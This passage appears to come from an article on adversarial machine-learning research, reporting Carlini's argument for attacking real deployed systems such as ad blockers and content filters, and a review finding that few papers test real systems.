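Carlini concluded that researchers should attack real systems, partly for scientific reasons. He asked whether an attack offered new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic threat model, and gave attacks on ad blockers as an example that meets all three criteria. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so a website that wants to show its ads can get a copy and study it. Real content filters and malware scanners also raise problems that a classifier on its own doesn't, such as unknown image processing or almost no chance to send queries. Carlini expected such problems to reveal the limits of existing methods. He said he cared less about whether a defense is robust than about whether researchers learn something new from it.

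A study of how networks generalize shouldn't lose funding because it scores 0 for relevance, as long as it isn't presented as evidence that products are in danger. The field could become more useful to companies without giving up much of this work. About 18 of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real systems. Doubling that number would have taken roughly six more papers a year across four large conferences.
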